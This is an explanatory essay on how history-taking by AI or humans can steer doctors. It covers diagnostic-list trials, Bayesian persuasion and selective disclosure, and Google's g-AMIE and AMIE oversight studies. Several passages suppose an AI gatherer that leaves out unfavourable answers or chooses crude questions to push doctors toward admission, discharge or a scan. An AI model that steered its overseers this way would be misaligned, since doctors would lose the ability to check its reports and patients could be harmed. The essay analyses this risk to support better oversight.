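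Ward doctors later changed the diagnosis for 22% of the patients an emergency doctor had seen alone and 10% of those a student had seen. The students had more time and fewer interruptions, while the doctors working alone saw about three times as many patients a day. Students also tend to take longer histories.

The study is one of the closer human parallels to an AI that only gathers information. The supervisors who relied on someone else's questions seem to have done better than the doctors who asked their own. It isn't clear how much the histories contributed, because the students' patients also had the benefit of a group discussion. Patients went to whichever doctor was free, so the two groups may have differed in ways the study didn't record.

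### Showing the possibilities first

If a doctor's first few ideas about a diagnosis guide their questions, suggesting other diagnoses before they start asking should help. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested this in a randomised trial with 297 GPs in England. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case, a more common illness than the one the patient had could explain some of the symptoms. For example, one patient had a clot in the lung that a GP could mistake for a chest infection. The GPs read a few lines about each patient and then asked for any other information they wanted, which a researcher on the telephone sent to their screens.

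One group had no help. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses for at least 20 seconds before they could ask anything. The list had 17 diagnoses on average, in random order. The third group asked their questions and gave a diagnosis first. They then saw a list of the conditions their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more or change their answer.

Average accuracy was 63% without help, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. The early list's advantage over no help was modest (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. Chance could easily explain the late list's smaller gain. The evidence that early lists beat late ones is weaker, because the confidence intervals for those two groups overlap (66% to 73% and 62% to 70%).

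The researchers detected no difference between the groups in how many questions the GPs asked or how long they took, so the early list probably didn't work by making GPs ask more. It may have led them to ask different questions or interpret the answers differently, but the researchers counted the questions without comparing their content. The Swiss students who were misled by a wrong diagnosis also asked as many questions as those who had heard no diagnosis, so the length of a history is a poor guide to its quality.

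The lists always contained the correct diagnosis, which a real system can't guarantee. Two GPs had also checked each list before the trial. The results don't show what would happen if the correct diagnosis were missing.

The study with actors tested a working version of the same idea, using software that displayed a list as soon as the GP entered the patient's complaint. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, with no clear increase in tests or consultation length. Every GP used the software in the second of two sessions, so practice could have helped, although accuracy did not clearly improve within either session.

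The software also let GPs mark each symptom as present or absent, which separates "no" from "not asked". They coded about 12 symptoms and signs per patient with it, compared with fewer than two in their usual system. Those counts exclude anything the GPs typed as ordinary text, so they exaggerate the difference in what the record contained.

### Confidence and the doctor's own guess

Kourtidis and colleagues, including two researchers from the earlier trials, tried to find out why early lists help. They expected a list to make GPs less sure of their first idea, and so more willing to search, weigh findings evenly and change their minds. In three online experiments with GPs in England, they found no clear and consistent effect of this kind.

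In the first, 194 GPs each gave an initial diagnosis for two patients, saw a list for one of them, and then read further, somewhat ambiguous information. Their certainty fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with the list and by 0.72 without it. They changed their diagnosis 50% of the time with the list and 47% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In the second experiment, 248 GPs could ask for up to seven further findings. The researchers had designed these findings, such as a normal resting ECG, to favour no particular diagnosis. GPs asked for slightly more of them when they had seen a list (4.4 against 4.2), though this could also be chance. After seeing a list, they also rated the findings as more supportive of their own first diagnosis, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Every GP saw the list only with the second patient, so the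 order of the cases might explain this result.

Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that the list had reassured the GPs because it usually contained the diagnosis they had just given. A GP who writes "angina" and then sees it on the screen may take this as confirmation. For the third experiment, the researchers recruited new GPs and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. The table compares GPs in the second and third experiments whose first diagnosis was the expected one.

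| | No list | List with the GP's own guess | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the first diagnosis | 18.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| Further findings requested, out of seven | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| How far neutral findings seemed to support the first diagnosis (0 to 10) | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

GPs changed their minds twice as often when the list of possible diagnoses omitted their first diagnosis as when it included it. But GPs who saw no list changed their minds about as often as those who saw a list without their first diagnosis, so omitting it at best undid a harm caused by including it. The groups compared were also recruited separately, and the experiment measured willingness to change, not accuracy. The first diagnosis fitted the patient's description and later findings did not contradict it, so keeping it was often reasonable.

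The concern applies to an AI that takes a history and then offers a differential diagnosis. The AI and the doctor will usually both come up with the obvious diagnosis, because they start from the same complaint. The doctor may then treat the agreement as a second opinion, even if neither has looked for anything else.

These results don't refute the earlier trial's. GPs in that trial saw the early list before committing to any view, whereas Kourtidis and colleagues asked for a diagnosis and a certainty rating first. Stating a view may make people reluctant to drop it. GPs in the earlier trial could also ask anything they liked, and asked 19 questions on average, while those in the later study chose from seven items in a short online task for a £10 voucher.

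Confidence predicted behaviour much better than the list did. In the second experiment, each extra point of certainty about the first diagnosis was associated with about 8% fewer requests for information and about one-third lower odds of changing the diagnosis. More confident GPs also saw more support in the neutral findings, by about half a point on the ten-point scale. However, the experiment did not randomise confidence, and some GPs may have had good reasons for theirs. Some may also tend to give high ratings in general, which would explain part of the link between certainty and perceived support but not the fewer requests.

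### Reading neutral findings as support

Psychologists call it information distortion when people read a finding as favouring the hypothesis they already prefer. It is easiest to see with neutral findings. For example, a finding that is equally common in heart failure and in lung clots should not change the odds between them.

In an invented example, a doctor thinks heart failure is twice as likely as a clot, then asks five questions whose answers favour neither diagnosis. If the doctor lets each answer raise the odds of heart failure by a fifth, the odds go from 2 to 1 to about 5 to 1 (2 × 1.2⁵). The probability rises from 67% to 83%, even though the answers provided no evidence for heart failure. A longer history can therefore make a doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis if the extra questions don't distinguish it from the alternatives.

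Distortion can involve overstating the case for the leading diagnosis, understating the case for its rival, or both. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* compared two ways of asking doctors to rate findings and recorded what they said as they did so. Some doctors used a single scale on which a finding could favour one diagnosis, the other or neither, while others rated the finding's support for each diagnosis separately. Both groups were equally likely to voice support for their leading diagnosis, but the group with separate scales spoke against the rival more often and also voiced more doubts about the leading diagnosis. The form that doctors fill in can therefore affect how they reason about a case, and estimates of distortion depend partly on how researchers measure it.

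Experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues show that doctors can read the same facts very differently. GPs read about a patient with constipation whose description suggested either irritable bowel syndrome or bowel cancer, and could then ask for the same set of further findings. Without a list, they rated these findings 7.3 out of 10 as support for irritable bowel syndrome and 3.2 as support for cancer. Distortion doesn't explain the whole gap, because one finding, the absence of blood in the stool, does count somewhat against cancer and made the set less neutral than the researchers had intended. The researchers suggest that doctors may also find support more readily for common, less serious illnesses.

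### When an AI chooses its own questions

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the value of each test against its cost. Both the system and the physicians it was compared with chose their own questions and tests. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes how the diagnostician gets a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests step by step before committing to one. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case, and another program scores the diagnosis.

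*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency admissions, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, and the article cites the technology site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would handle such difficult cases in a real hospital.

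The study can't show how much of the AI's large lead came from better questions, because MAI-DxO and the physicians differed both in the facts they gathered and in the knowledge they used to interpret them. The physicians scored higher with reference materials, which suggests that knowledge accounts for some of the gap, although they could also have used those materials to decide what to ask. The scores also reflect the choice of tests. When a case doesn't contain the requested information, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic answer, so a diagnostician who asks about something the original doctors never checked learns nothing true about the patient.

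Researchers could help separate the two explanations by giving physicians the questions, tests and results that MAI-DxO had collected, and giving MAI-DxO what the physicians had collected. If physicians with the AI's information came close to 83% on the hardest cases, the AI's choice of questions and tests would explain most of the gap. If they stayed near 36%, its advantage would lie mainly in how it interpreted the information.

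## How far can true information steer a careful decider?

Some of the doctors in the experiments on labels and lists reasoned badly, for instance when they read neutral findings as support for their first idea. But true reports can steer even someone who avoids such errors, as the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion*. They describe a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants only to reach the right verdict. The prosecutor decides whom to summon, which forensic tests to run and what to ask expert witnesses, but must report the results in full. The judge knows how and why the prosecutor made these choices, and she revises her beliefs correctly using Bayes's rule, which combines a starting probability (the prior) with new evidence to give an updated one (the posterior). The prosecutor can still raise the conviction rate.

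### How a truthful test can double admissions

The numbers in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example can also describe a hospital. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with the same complaint have a serious illness, and the doctor admits anyone whose chance of being seriously ill is at least 0.5, which means the doctor considers a needless admission as bad as a missed illness. Without further information, each patient's chance is 0.3, so the doctor admits nobody and is right about 70 of the 100.

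Now a gatherer that favours admissions, perhaps because the hospital earns money from them, chooses a test. A perfect test would lead to 30 admissions and no mistakes. The gatherer picks a cruder one, which comes back positive for all 30 patients with the illness and for 30 of the 70 without it. Half of the 60 patients who test positive are ill, so a positive result means the chance of illness is exactly 0.5, and the doctor admits all 60. The 40 patients who test negative don't have the illness and go home.

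The doctor is again right about 70 patients: the 40 who went home and the 30 who needed a bed. The test has replaced 30 missed illnesses with 30 needless admissions, which by this doctor's standards is no improvement. Yet nobody lied, the doctor knew how crude the test was, and sending the positive patients home would have been no better. (An even chance is a tie, and the model assumes that ties go the gatherer's way. A very slightly more accurate test would break the tie and produce almost as many admissions.)

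The table compares tests that all detect every case of the illness but differ in how often they are positive for other patients.

| Positive among patients without the illness | Positive results per 100 patients | Chance of illness after a positive result | Admissions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1.00 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 in 7 | 40 | 0.75 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 in 7 | 50 | 0.60 | 50 | 80 |
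| 3 in 7 | 60 | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
| 4 in 7 | 70 | 0.43 | 0 | 70 |

If the gatherer chooses the crudest test, it fails to steer the doctor, because a positive result no longer raises the chance to 0.5 and the doctor ignores it. A careful doctor who knows how good a test is can always ignore weak results this way, and so never does worse on average with the test than without it. Steering leaves the doctor worse off only in comparison with the better test that the gatherer could have chosen.

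When an AI takes a patient's medical history, a question can serve as the test. If it asks whether the patient gets out of breath on the stairs, nearly everyone who is seriously ill may say yes, but so may many people who aren't. An AI that never asks the narrower follow-up question has in effect chosen the crude test.

### Why beliefs must average out

Whatever test the gatherer chooses, the possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior. In the example, the doctor's estimate ends up at 0 for 40% of patients and at 0.5 for the other 60%, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior. A doctor who expected a test to raise the estimate on average should have held the higher estimate before seeing any result. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, meaning that for any set of posteriors with the right average, some test produces them.

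So the gatherer cannot make a careful doctor more worried on average, but it can choose how the worry is spread across patients. This matters because the doctor's decision changes suddenly at 0.5. The doctor sends a patient home at both 0.3 and 0, so lowering 40 patients to 0 loses the gatherer no admissions and lets the other 60 rise to the threshold.

The constraint also limits how often the gatherer can bring about admission. If the prior is *p* and the doctor admits when the chance is *t* or above, the limit is *p*/*t* of cases, here 0.3/0.5 = 60%. A doctor who required a chance of at least 0.9 would admit at most a third.

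A gatherer can also steer the doctor towards discharge, which is closer to the case of the breathless patient who never gets a scan. Suppose the doctor considers a missed illness four times as bad as a needless admission, and so sends patients home only if their chance of illness is 0.2 or less. With no further information, the doctor admits all 1,000 patients, 300 of whom are ill. A gatherer that favours discharge can choose a test that identifies 125 patients as certainly ill and leaves the other 875 with a chance of illness of exactly 0.2. The doctor then sends those 875 home, including 175 who are ill. With a perfect test, the doctor would have sent home only the 700 who were not ill.

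Kamenica and Gentzkow identify two conditions that together let a gatherer gain. The decider must not already be doing what the gatherer favours, and a small change in belief must leave the decision unchanged. If a doctor adjusted a dose in proportion to the probability of illness, a gatherer that favours higher doses couldn't gain, because the average dose would stay the same. But many medical decisions have cut-offs, such as the one in the Wells score. Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that closer agreement between gatherer and decider can sometimes reduce how much information gets through, so it doesn't reliably prevent steering.

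### Fixing the method in advance

In the admissions example, a positive result only just justifies admitting a patient. Suppose the gatherer secretly repeats the test on the 40 patients who tested negative and reports any new positives. If the second result is independent of the first, about 17 more patients test positive. That makes 77 positives, of whom 30 are ill, so a patient reported as positive has a 0.39 chance of being ill. A doctor who knew about the repeats would admit nobody, but a doctor who doesn't know about them admits all 77.

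The gatherer can steer a careful decider this far only if it commits to its method before it sees any results and the decider knows it will keep that commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this a strong assumption but give cases where it roughly holds. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a gatherer that can't commit never gains more than one that can, so the 60% ceiling holds for any kind of communication with a careful decider.

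Commitment can be partial. In an experiment presented by Frechette (2017), the sender announced a plan and could then secretly revise it. The experimenters could vary the probability that the announced plan determined the message, from no commitment to full commitment.

### Stopping while the answers look good

A gatherer that shares every answer as it arrives can steer the decider by choosing when to stop collecting, without committing to anything. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) models such a gatherer, who never knows more than the decider. One of its examples is a committee chair who can keep a discussion going or call a vote.

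Suppose one patient in three has the illness, the doctor admits a patient once the probability of illness reaches 0.5, and each answer doubles or halves the odds of illness. If the gatherer always asks three questions, the doctor admits 42% of patients. This rises to 54% if the gatherer stops early whenever the answers justify admission. The extra admissions are patients whose first answer raised the odds and whose next two would have lowered them. With no limit on the number of questions, the share rises to 67%, which is again the ceiling *p*/*t*.

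Suspicion doesn't help the doctor here. If a gatherer withholds an answer, the doctor can suspect that the answer was unwelcome. But if the gatherer never asked the question, it doesn't know the answer either, so the doctor can't infer the answer from the omission. A gatherer can steer this way even if it hands over a word-for-word transcript.

The doctor can, however, ask the patient directly. In Brocas and Carrillo's model, a decider who can gather information herself, with some effort, is harder to steer, because the gatherer must supply enough that asking more isn't worth the effort. The gatherer's advantage is proportional to that effort and disappears when asking takes none. For a doctor with the patient in the next room, asking may take a minute or two. But the model assumes that the decider knows what is left to find out, and a doctor reading the AI's file may not.

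### A decider who takes the report at face value

Deciders who overlook selection are easier to steer. Suppose ten independent findings bear on whether a patient has an illness. Five double the odds and five halve them, so a doctor who starts at a probability of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) and reads all ten stays at 0.2. If the gatherer reports only four findings for the illness and one against, a doctor who overlooks the selection multiplies the odds by 8, which makes them 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. All five findings are true, and including the one against the illness makes the report look balanced.

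Unlike the careful doctor, this doctor can do worse with the report than without it. If the threshold is 0.5, the doctor now admits the patient, but would have sent the patient home based on either the prior alone or the full evidence.

Many people do read selected evidence this way, even when they know how it was selected. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if needed to make up three. Someone who guessed "above" might see 130, 110, 130 and 150, with two numbers missing. The four visible numbers average 130. But both missing numbers must be below 100, so each is 70 on average, and the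 correct estimate is 110.

Participants had to answer questions about the computer's rule correctly before they could start, but a substantial fraction still averaged only the numbers they could see. More people neglected the missing numbers when the numbers were harder to work with, even though the missing ones were no harder to infer. An on-screen reminder to consider the missing numbers roughly halved this neglect. Enke concludes that for many people the missing numbers never came to mind. A busy doctor with a complicated patient may similarly overlook information that isn't shown, though the experiment used abstract puzzles.

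People do better when someone is openly trying to persuade them. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students at two New York universities. A sender drew lettered balls from an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow and could show some of them to a receiver, who estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher. A ball marked A was the best evidence for red, since A made up 45% of the red urn's balls and 10% of the yellow urn's.

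When the sender had drawn a single ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance that the urn was red at 0.82 on average, which is almost exactly right. When the sender had drawn 50 balls and chose an A to show, they put it at 0.64. They allowed for the selection, but not enough. A yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time, so an A from a sender who always picks the best ball is almost no evidence for red, and the estimate should be about 0.50.

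A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", showed their best evidence when the urn was red but held it back when it was yellow, and earned less as a result. They made up 9% of senders in one version of the game and 17% in another. Because of them, an A was slightly more informative than theory predicts, but across all messages in the 50-ball version, receivers' estimates were still about 10 points too high.

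### When scepticism forces disclosure

If a decider assumes the worst about anything missing, selective reporting can hurt the gatherer's case. In the example with ten findings, suppose the doctor knows that the gatherer has all ten, could easily report them all and favours admission. On reading four for and one against, the doctor assumes that the other five all count against the illness. Four for and six against cut the odds to 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06. The gatherer would do better to report the fifth favourable finding too, which would bring the probability back to 0.2. The doctor would then be right to assume that the remaining four count against the illness, so the gatherer would gain nothing by hiding them.

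Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call the result unravelling. The sender with the best evidence reveals it to stand out from those who stay silent. Silence then looks worse, so the sender with the next-best evidence reveals it too, and this continues until only those with the worst evidence have a reason to say nothing. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008), a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost, counting purchase and fuel. If such a chart left out repairs, a sceptical customer would assume that this model breaks down often, so a salesman with good repair figures would include them.

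The argument works only if the gatherer can report everything. If it can report only five findings, it will choose the five favourable ones. A doctor who knows this can conclude only that at least five of the ten findings were favourable, which happens for about 92% of patients with the illness and 21% of those without. This raises the probability of illness from 0.2 to 0.52.

| What the gatherer reports | How the doctor reads it | Probability of illness |
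|---|---|---|
| All ten findings | At face value | 0.20 |
| Four for, one against | At face value | 0.67 |
| Four for, one against | Assumes the missing five count against | 0.06 |
| Five for | At face value | 0.89 |
| Five for | Knows these are the best five of ten | 0.52 |

In the last row, the doctor's estimate is right on average over all the patients who produce such a report, but far too high for this patient. Requiring a gatherer to report a certain number of facts doesn't help when it has many more to choose from. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, senders with 10 or 50 balls already showed nearly as many as the rules allowed, and the problem was which ones they showed.

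Unravelling also fails if the decider can't tell whether the gatherer knew the missing fact. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) uses this point to explain why company managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts. Investors don't know whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so they can't treat every silence as bad news.

If an AI asks only some patients about bed rest, a doctor reading a record that doesn't mention it can't tell whether the AI didn't ask or left out the answer. Even a perfectly careful doctor must then allow for some chance that the patient was on bed rest. An AI whose goal is to get the patient scanned for a clot therefore gains by leaving out a "no".

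Real people may also fail to be sceptical enough. In a laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* found that senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. The senders expected that disclosing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

### When gatherers compete

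A second gatherer with the opposite interest can leave the decider with less to work out. If one gatherer reports the five findings for the illness and the other reports the five against, a doctor who just counts them arrives at 0.2 without needing to doubt either report.

Courts and newspapers rely on competition between interested parties to bring out the truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that this works only under certain conditions. A sophisticated decider who knows which facts could be found and what the gatherer wants may not need competition. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed decider, competition is generally not enough, because rivals may all prefer to hide the same fact. But if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for what the decider doesn't know.

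Later work let the rivals choose what to investigate as well as what to report. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) found that more competition tends to bring out more information. In its model, any gatherer can run any test, including one tied to a rival's results, so it can always expose what the rival left vague. A gatherer with fewer tests available might not be able to do this.

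Wu and Ye's experiment in *Competition in Persuasion* supports the theory for both one gatherer and two. A sender working alone used a noisy test, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict, and receivers followed its suggestions. Two competing senders, who took turns and could see each other's results, revealed more in total. According to a University of Southern California news release about Brocas and Carrillo's work, competition also weakens steering through early stopping and in some circumstances removes it.

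Two copies of the same AI would not be rivals in this sense, because they would probably ask similar questions and leave similar gaps.

### How well the theory fits an AI taking a history

These results prove that a gatherer can, without saying anything false, steer a decider who reasons correctly, but they cannot show that any particular AI does so. The 60% figure comes from a gatherer that chose its test to maximise admissions, and an AI without that aim would choose exactly that test only by accident. Its questions might come close to a perfect test, or favour admission for some complaints and discharge for others. But a bias can matter without maximising admissions, since in the table of tests a false positive for one patient in seven already produces ten extra admissions per hundred.

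Researchers have started to put language models in the sender's role. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to evaluate how well language models persuade. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuading model explains during the conversation how its information works, instead of committing in advance. This explanation helps a careful decider only if it is true. Also, a language model that persuades well when assigned to persuade someone may not try to do so when taking a medical history.

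The assumption of commitment fits AI better than it fits most people. A hospital can run one version of an AI on thousands of patients, and it will use much the same method on each, though a conversational system adapts its questions to the answers. But the careful decider in the model knows the method, while a doctor usually doesn't know how often the AI asks about bed rest or how many patients without a clot would have produced the same summary. So the doctor can't tell a test that is wrong for one in seven healthy patients from one that is wrong for four in seven. The 60% ceiling then no longer applies, just as it didn't when the test was secretly repeated and led to 77 admissions. Nor is there still a guarantee that the information does no harm on average.

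The conditions for unravelling are poorly met when an AI interviews a patient and summarises the answers for a doctor. The doctor knows the standard questions about breathlessness and could treat a missing answer as a warning. But an open-ended interview could cover hundreds of topics, and a summary has room for only a few. The doctor also can't tell whether the AI left something out or never asked, unless the AI records every "no". To be sceptical, the doctor must know which way the AI is biased, and perhaps nobody knows this if the bias comes from training data.

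The basic model also leaves out wording. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds it as a separate element called framing, which can change beliefs in ways that Bayes's rule doesn't justify. So a label such as "known heart failure" can add to any effect of the choice of questions.

The same mathematics can help designers who want the doctor to decide well. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that shows a person some of the true facts about a case to improve the decision. If the person considers only the facts shown, simple methods of choosing them work almost as well as the best possible method. If the person also asks why the algorithm chose those facts, the best method is more complex and may confuse someone who takes the facts at face value. A hospital's doctors probably include both kinds of reader, so a summary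 designed for one could mislead the other.

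## What happened when an AI took the history and a doctor signed off?

In 2025, Google researchers tested g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), an AI that questioned patients but had to leave any diagnosis or advice to a doctor (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). Another version of AMIE has since interviewed real patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. Both studies mainly measured the quality of the AI's work, so they give only indirect evidence of its influence on doctors.

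### How g-AMIE works

The interview is a text chat with three phases. In the first, g-AMIE takes a broad history, covering the main complaint, past illnesses, medicines, and family and social circumstances. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the patient and decides whether to keep asking. It moves to the second phase when it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis or reaches a turn limit.

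In the second phase, g-AMIE keeps a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them. It revises the list after each answer and uses it to choose the next question. If the breathless patient's first answers put heart failure and a chest infection on the list but not a clot, the later questions will mostly be about the first two. In the third phase, g-AMIE summarises what the patient has said, invites corrections and explains that a doctor will see the transcript.

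A separate program checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

This ban applies to what g-AMIE tells the patient, not the doctor. After the chat, another program writes a note with four parts: what the patient reported, any measurements, an assessment and a plan. The assessment gives a likely diagnosis and alternatives, with reasons. The program also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps. The overseeing doctor sees the transcript, the note and the draft side by side, and can edit the note and the draft. The doctor then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

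So the patient never hears an unchecked diagnosis, but the doctor starts with a diagnosis, a plan and a ready-to-send letter. A mistake in the summary can carry over into the assessment. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and then argued that an inflamed gallbladder, which typically causes such pain, was less likely.

K Health, an online clinic, already uses a similar arrangement. Its chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments, and licensed clinicians review the transcripts.

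### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues had actors play 60 patients by text chat. Each actor played the same patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (NP or PA), clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers were not allowed to give advice and had to write a note and a draft message. More experienced doctors, who did not know who had taken each history, then oversaw all the cases and were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

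| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | NPs and PAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnostic assessment | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The warning signs were ten "red flags" that examiners had listed for each scenario. g-AMIE covered more of them than the human groups but still missed over a third. Not every miss was an error, because even a very good clinician would not ask about all ten. An automatic grader compared the diagnoses with each scenario's known answer. The right diagnosis was either g-AMIE's first choice or one of its listed alternatives in 91.7% of cases.

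The comparison was unfair to the human clinicians. Stutz and Harris (2025) point out in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the researchers designed the workflow for an AI and gave the clinicians no training in it, so the results probably underestimate the clinicians considerably. Doctors in particular learn to form a diagnosis as they question a patient and aren't used to keeping it to themselves. Raters judged 90% of g-AMIE's interviews to be free of individual advice, compared with 91.7% of those by NPs and PAs and only 71.7% of those by doctors.

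Overseeing g-AMIE took doctors about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. The figure for full consultations comes from an earlier AMIE study, so this was not a randomised comparison. Overseers described the work as mentally demanding. They spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those handled by humans, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

### Did the overseeing doctors add anything?

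The overseeing doctors' edits rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. Independent raters judged that the edits made the diagnostic assessment better in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worse in 13 (21.7%) and neither in the other 43. They also judged the doctor's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one.

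These results fit two explanations. g-AMIE may have been so good that the doctors had little to add, or the doctors may have had little basis for forming their own view, since they knew only what g-AMIE had asked about and read its conclusion alongside the answers.

The human groups provide some support for the first explanation. The first-listed diagnosis was wrong in 11 of g-AMIE's cases, 28 of the early-career doctors' and 22 of the NPs' and PAs'. The overseers' edits improved 4, 12 and 10 assessments respectively, or 36% to 45% of the number of wrong diagnoses in each group. So the overseers may have been about equally good at correcting each group's mistakes, and g-AMIE made fewer. The comparison is rough, because an edit can also improve an assessment whose first diagnosis is already right.

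The same figures suggest that the overseers left many wrong diagnoses uncorrected, which fits the second explanation. They also accepted 56 of the 60 messages (93.3%) from NPs and PAs, the same number as from g-AMIE, although the NPs and PAs had twice as many wrong first diagnoses. Some of those messages may have been acceptable because the overseer had corrected them or because the next steps were sensible anyway. Still, this acceptance rate is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right.

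Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the harm done by some edits could partly be regression towards the mean, because a change to an assessment already near the top of the scale is more likely to lower its rating than to raise it. The overseers also had no special training and often edited for brevity, for instance by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. The raters may have valued what the overseers removed.

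The design cannot separate the two explanations, because no group of overseers received the transcript without an assessment. Suppose one doctor could have diagnosed 49 of the 60 patients correctly from g-AMIE's transcripts alone. Another could have diagnosed only 35, but always adopts the assessment's first diagnosis. If g-AMIE's first diagnosis is right in 49 cases, both doctors sign off on 49 correct diagnoses. The trial would not distinguish them, although only the first could catch the AI's mistakes.

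Even a group that saw only the transcript would depend on g-AMIE's choice of questions. The overseers could not question the patient themselves, and in interviews afterwards they said they wanted more flexible ways to make contact. Brocas and Carrillo's model suggests this restriction matters, because a gatherer has less power over a decider who can easily find things out herself.

The trial also didn't test how doctors treat a report they know comes from an AI. The overseers didn't know whether a machine had written the note, so the trial couldn't test for automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny. In a hospital they would know, which could make them more trusting or more suspicious.

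### AMIE in a real clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE's interviews with patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The preprint appeared in March 2026. The journal version followed in *The Lancet* in October, and Schaekermann (2026) announced it for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Of the 114 patients who enrolled, 100 completed the chat, and the analysis covers the 98 of them who also attended their appointment.

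All the patients had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint, and staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. Up to five days before the visit, each patient chatted with AMIE, which could not see their medical records. A doctor watched every chat live and talked to the patient afterwards to correct any errors.

Unlike g-AMIE, this version of AMIE was allowed to tell patients the possible diagnoses. It did so at the end of the chat, framing them as something to discuss with their doctor. Before the visit, the clinic doctor received the transcript and a summary, including the list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, but the researchers kept it from both the patient and the doctor.

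AMIE's suggestions could therefore reach the doctor through either the document or the patient. A doctor who hadn't opened the document might still hear "the chatbot thinks it's my gallbladder". Diagnosis momentum, as Croskerry describes it, often starts this way.

Unlike g-AMIE's overseers, the doctor in the clinic could question and examine the patient. Some doctors told interviewers that AMIE had changed the visit from gathering information to verifying it, which left more time for advice and for exploring the patient's concerns. But a doctor who is verifying AMIE's information is less likely to uncover something that AMIE never asked about.

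An open interview can also correct the reason for a visit recorded at booking. The researchers excluded two patients because their concerns, one related to pregnancy and one about mental health, were outside the study's scope. Both concerns came up only in the chat, and the clinic's booking records listed different reasons.

### Safety and changes in behaviour

The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat under the study's safety rules, which covered risk of harm, serious distress and a patient's request to end the session. They did sometimes correct AMIE or add to what it had said. In one chat, AMIE said an operation was still to come when the patient had already had it. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the *Lancet* version lists one hallucination and five chats with added clinical information. A doctor later rated one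 conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

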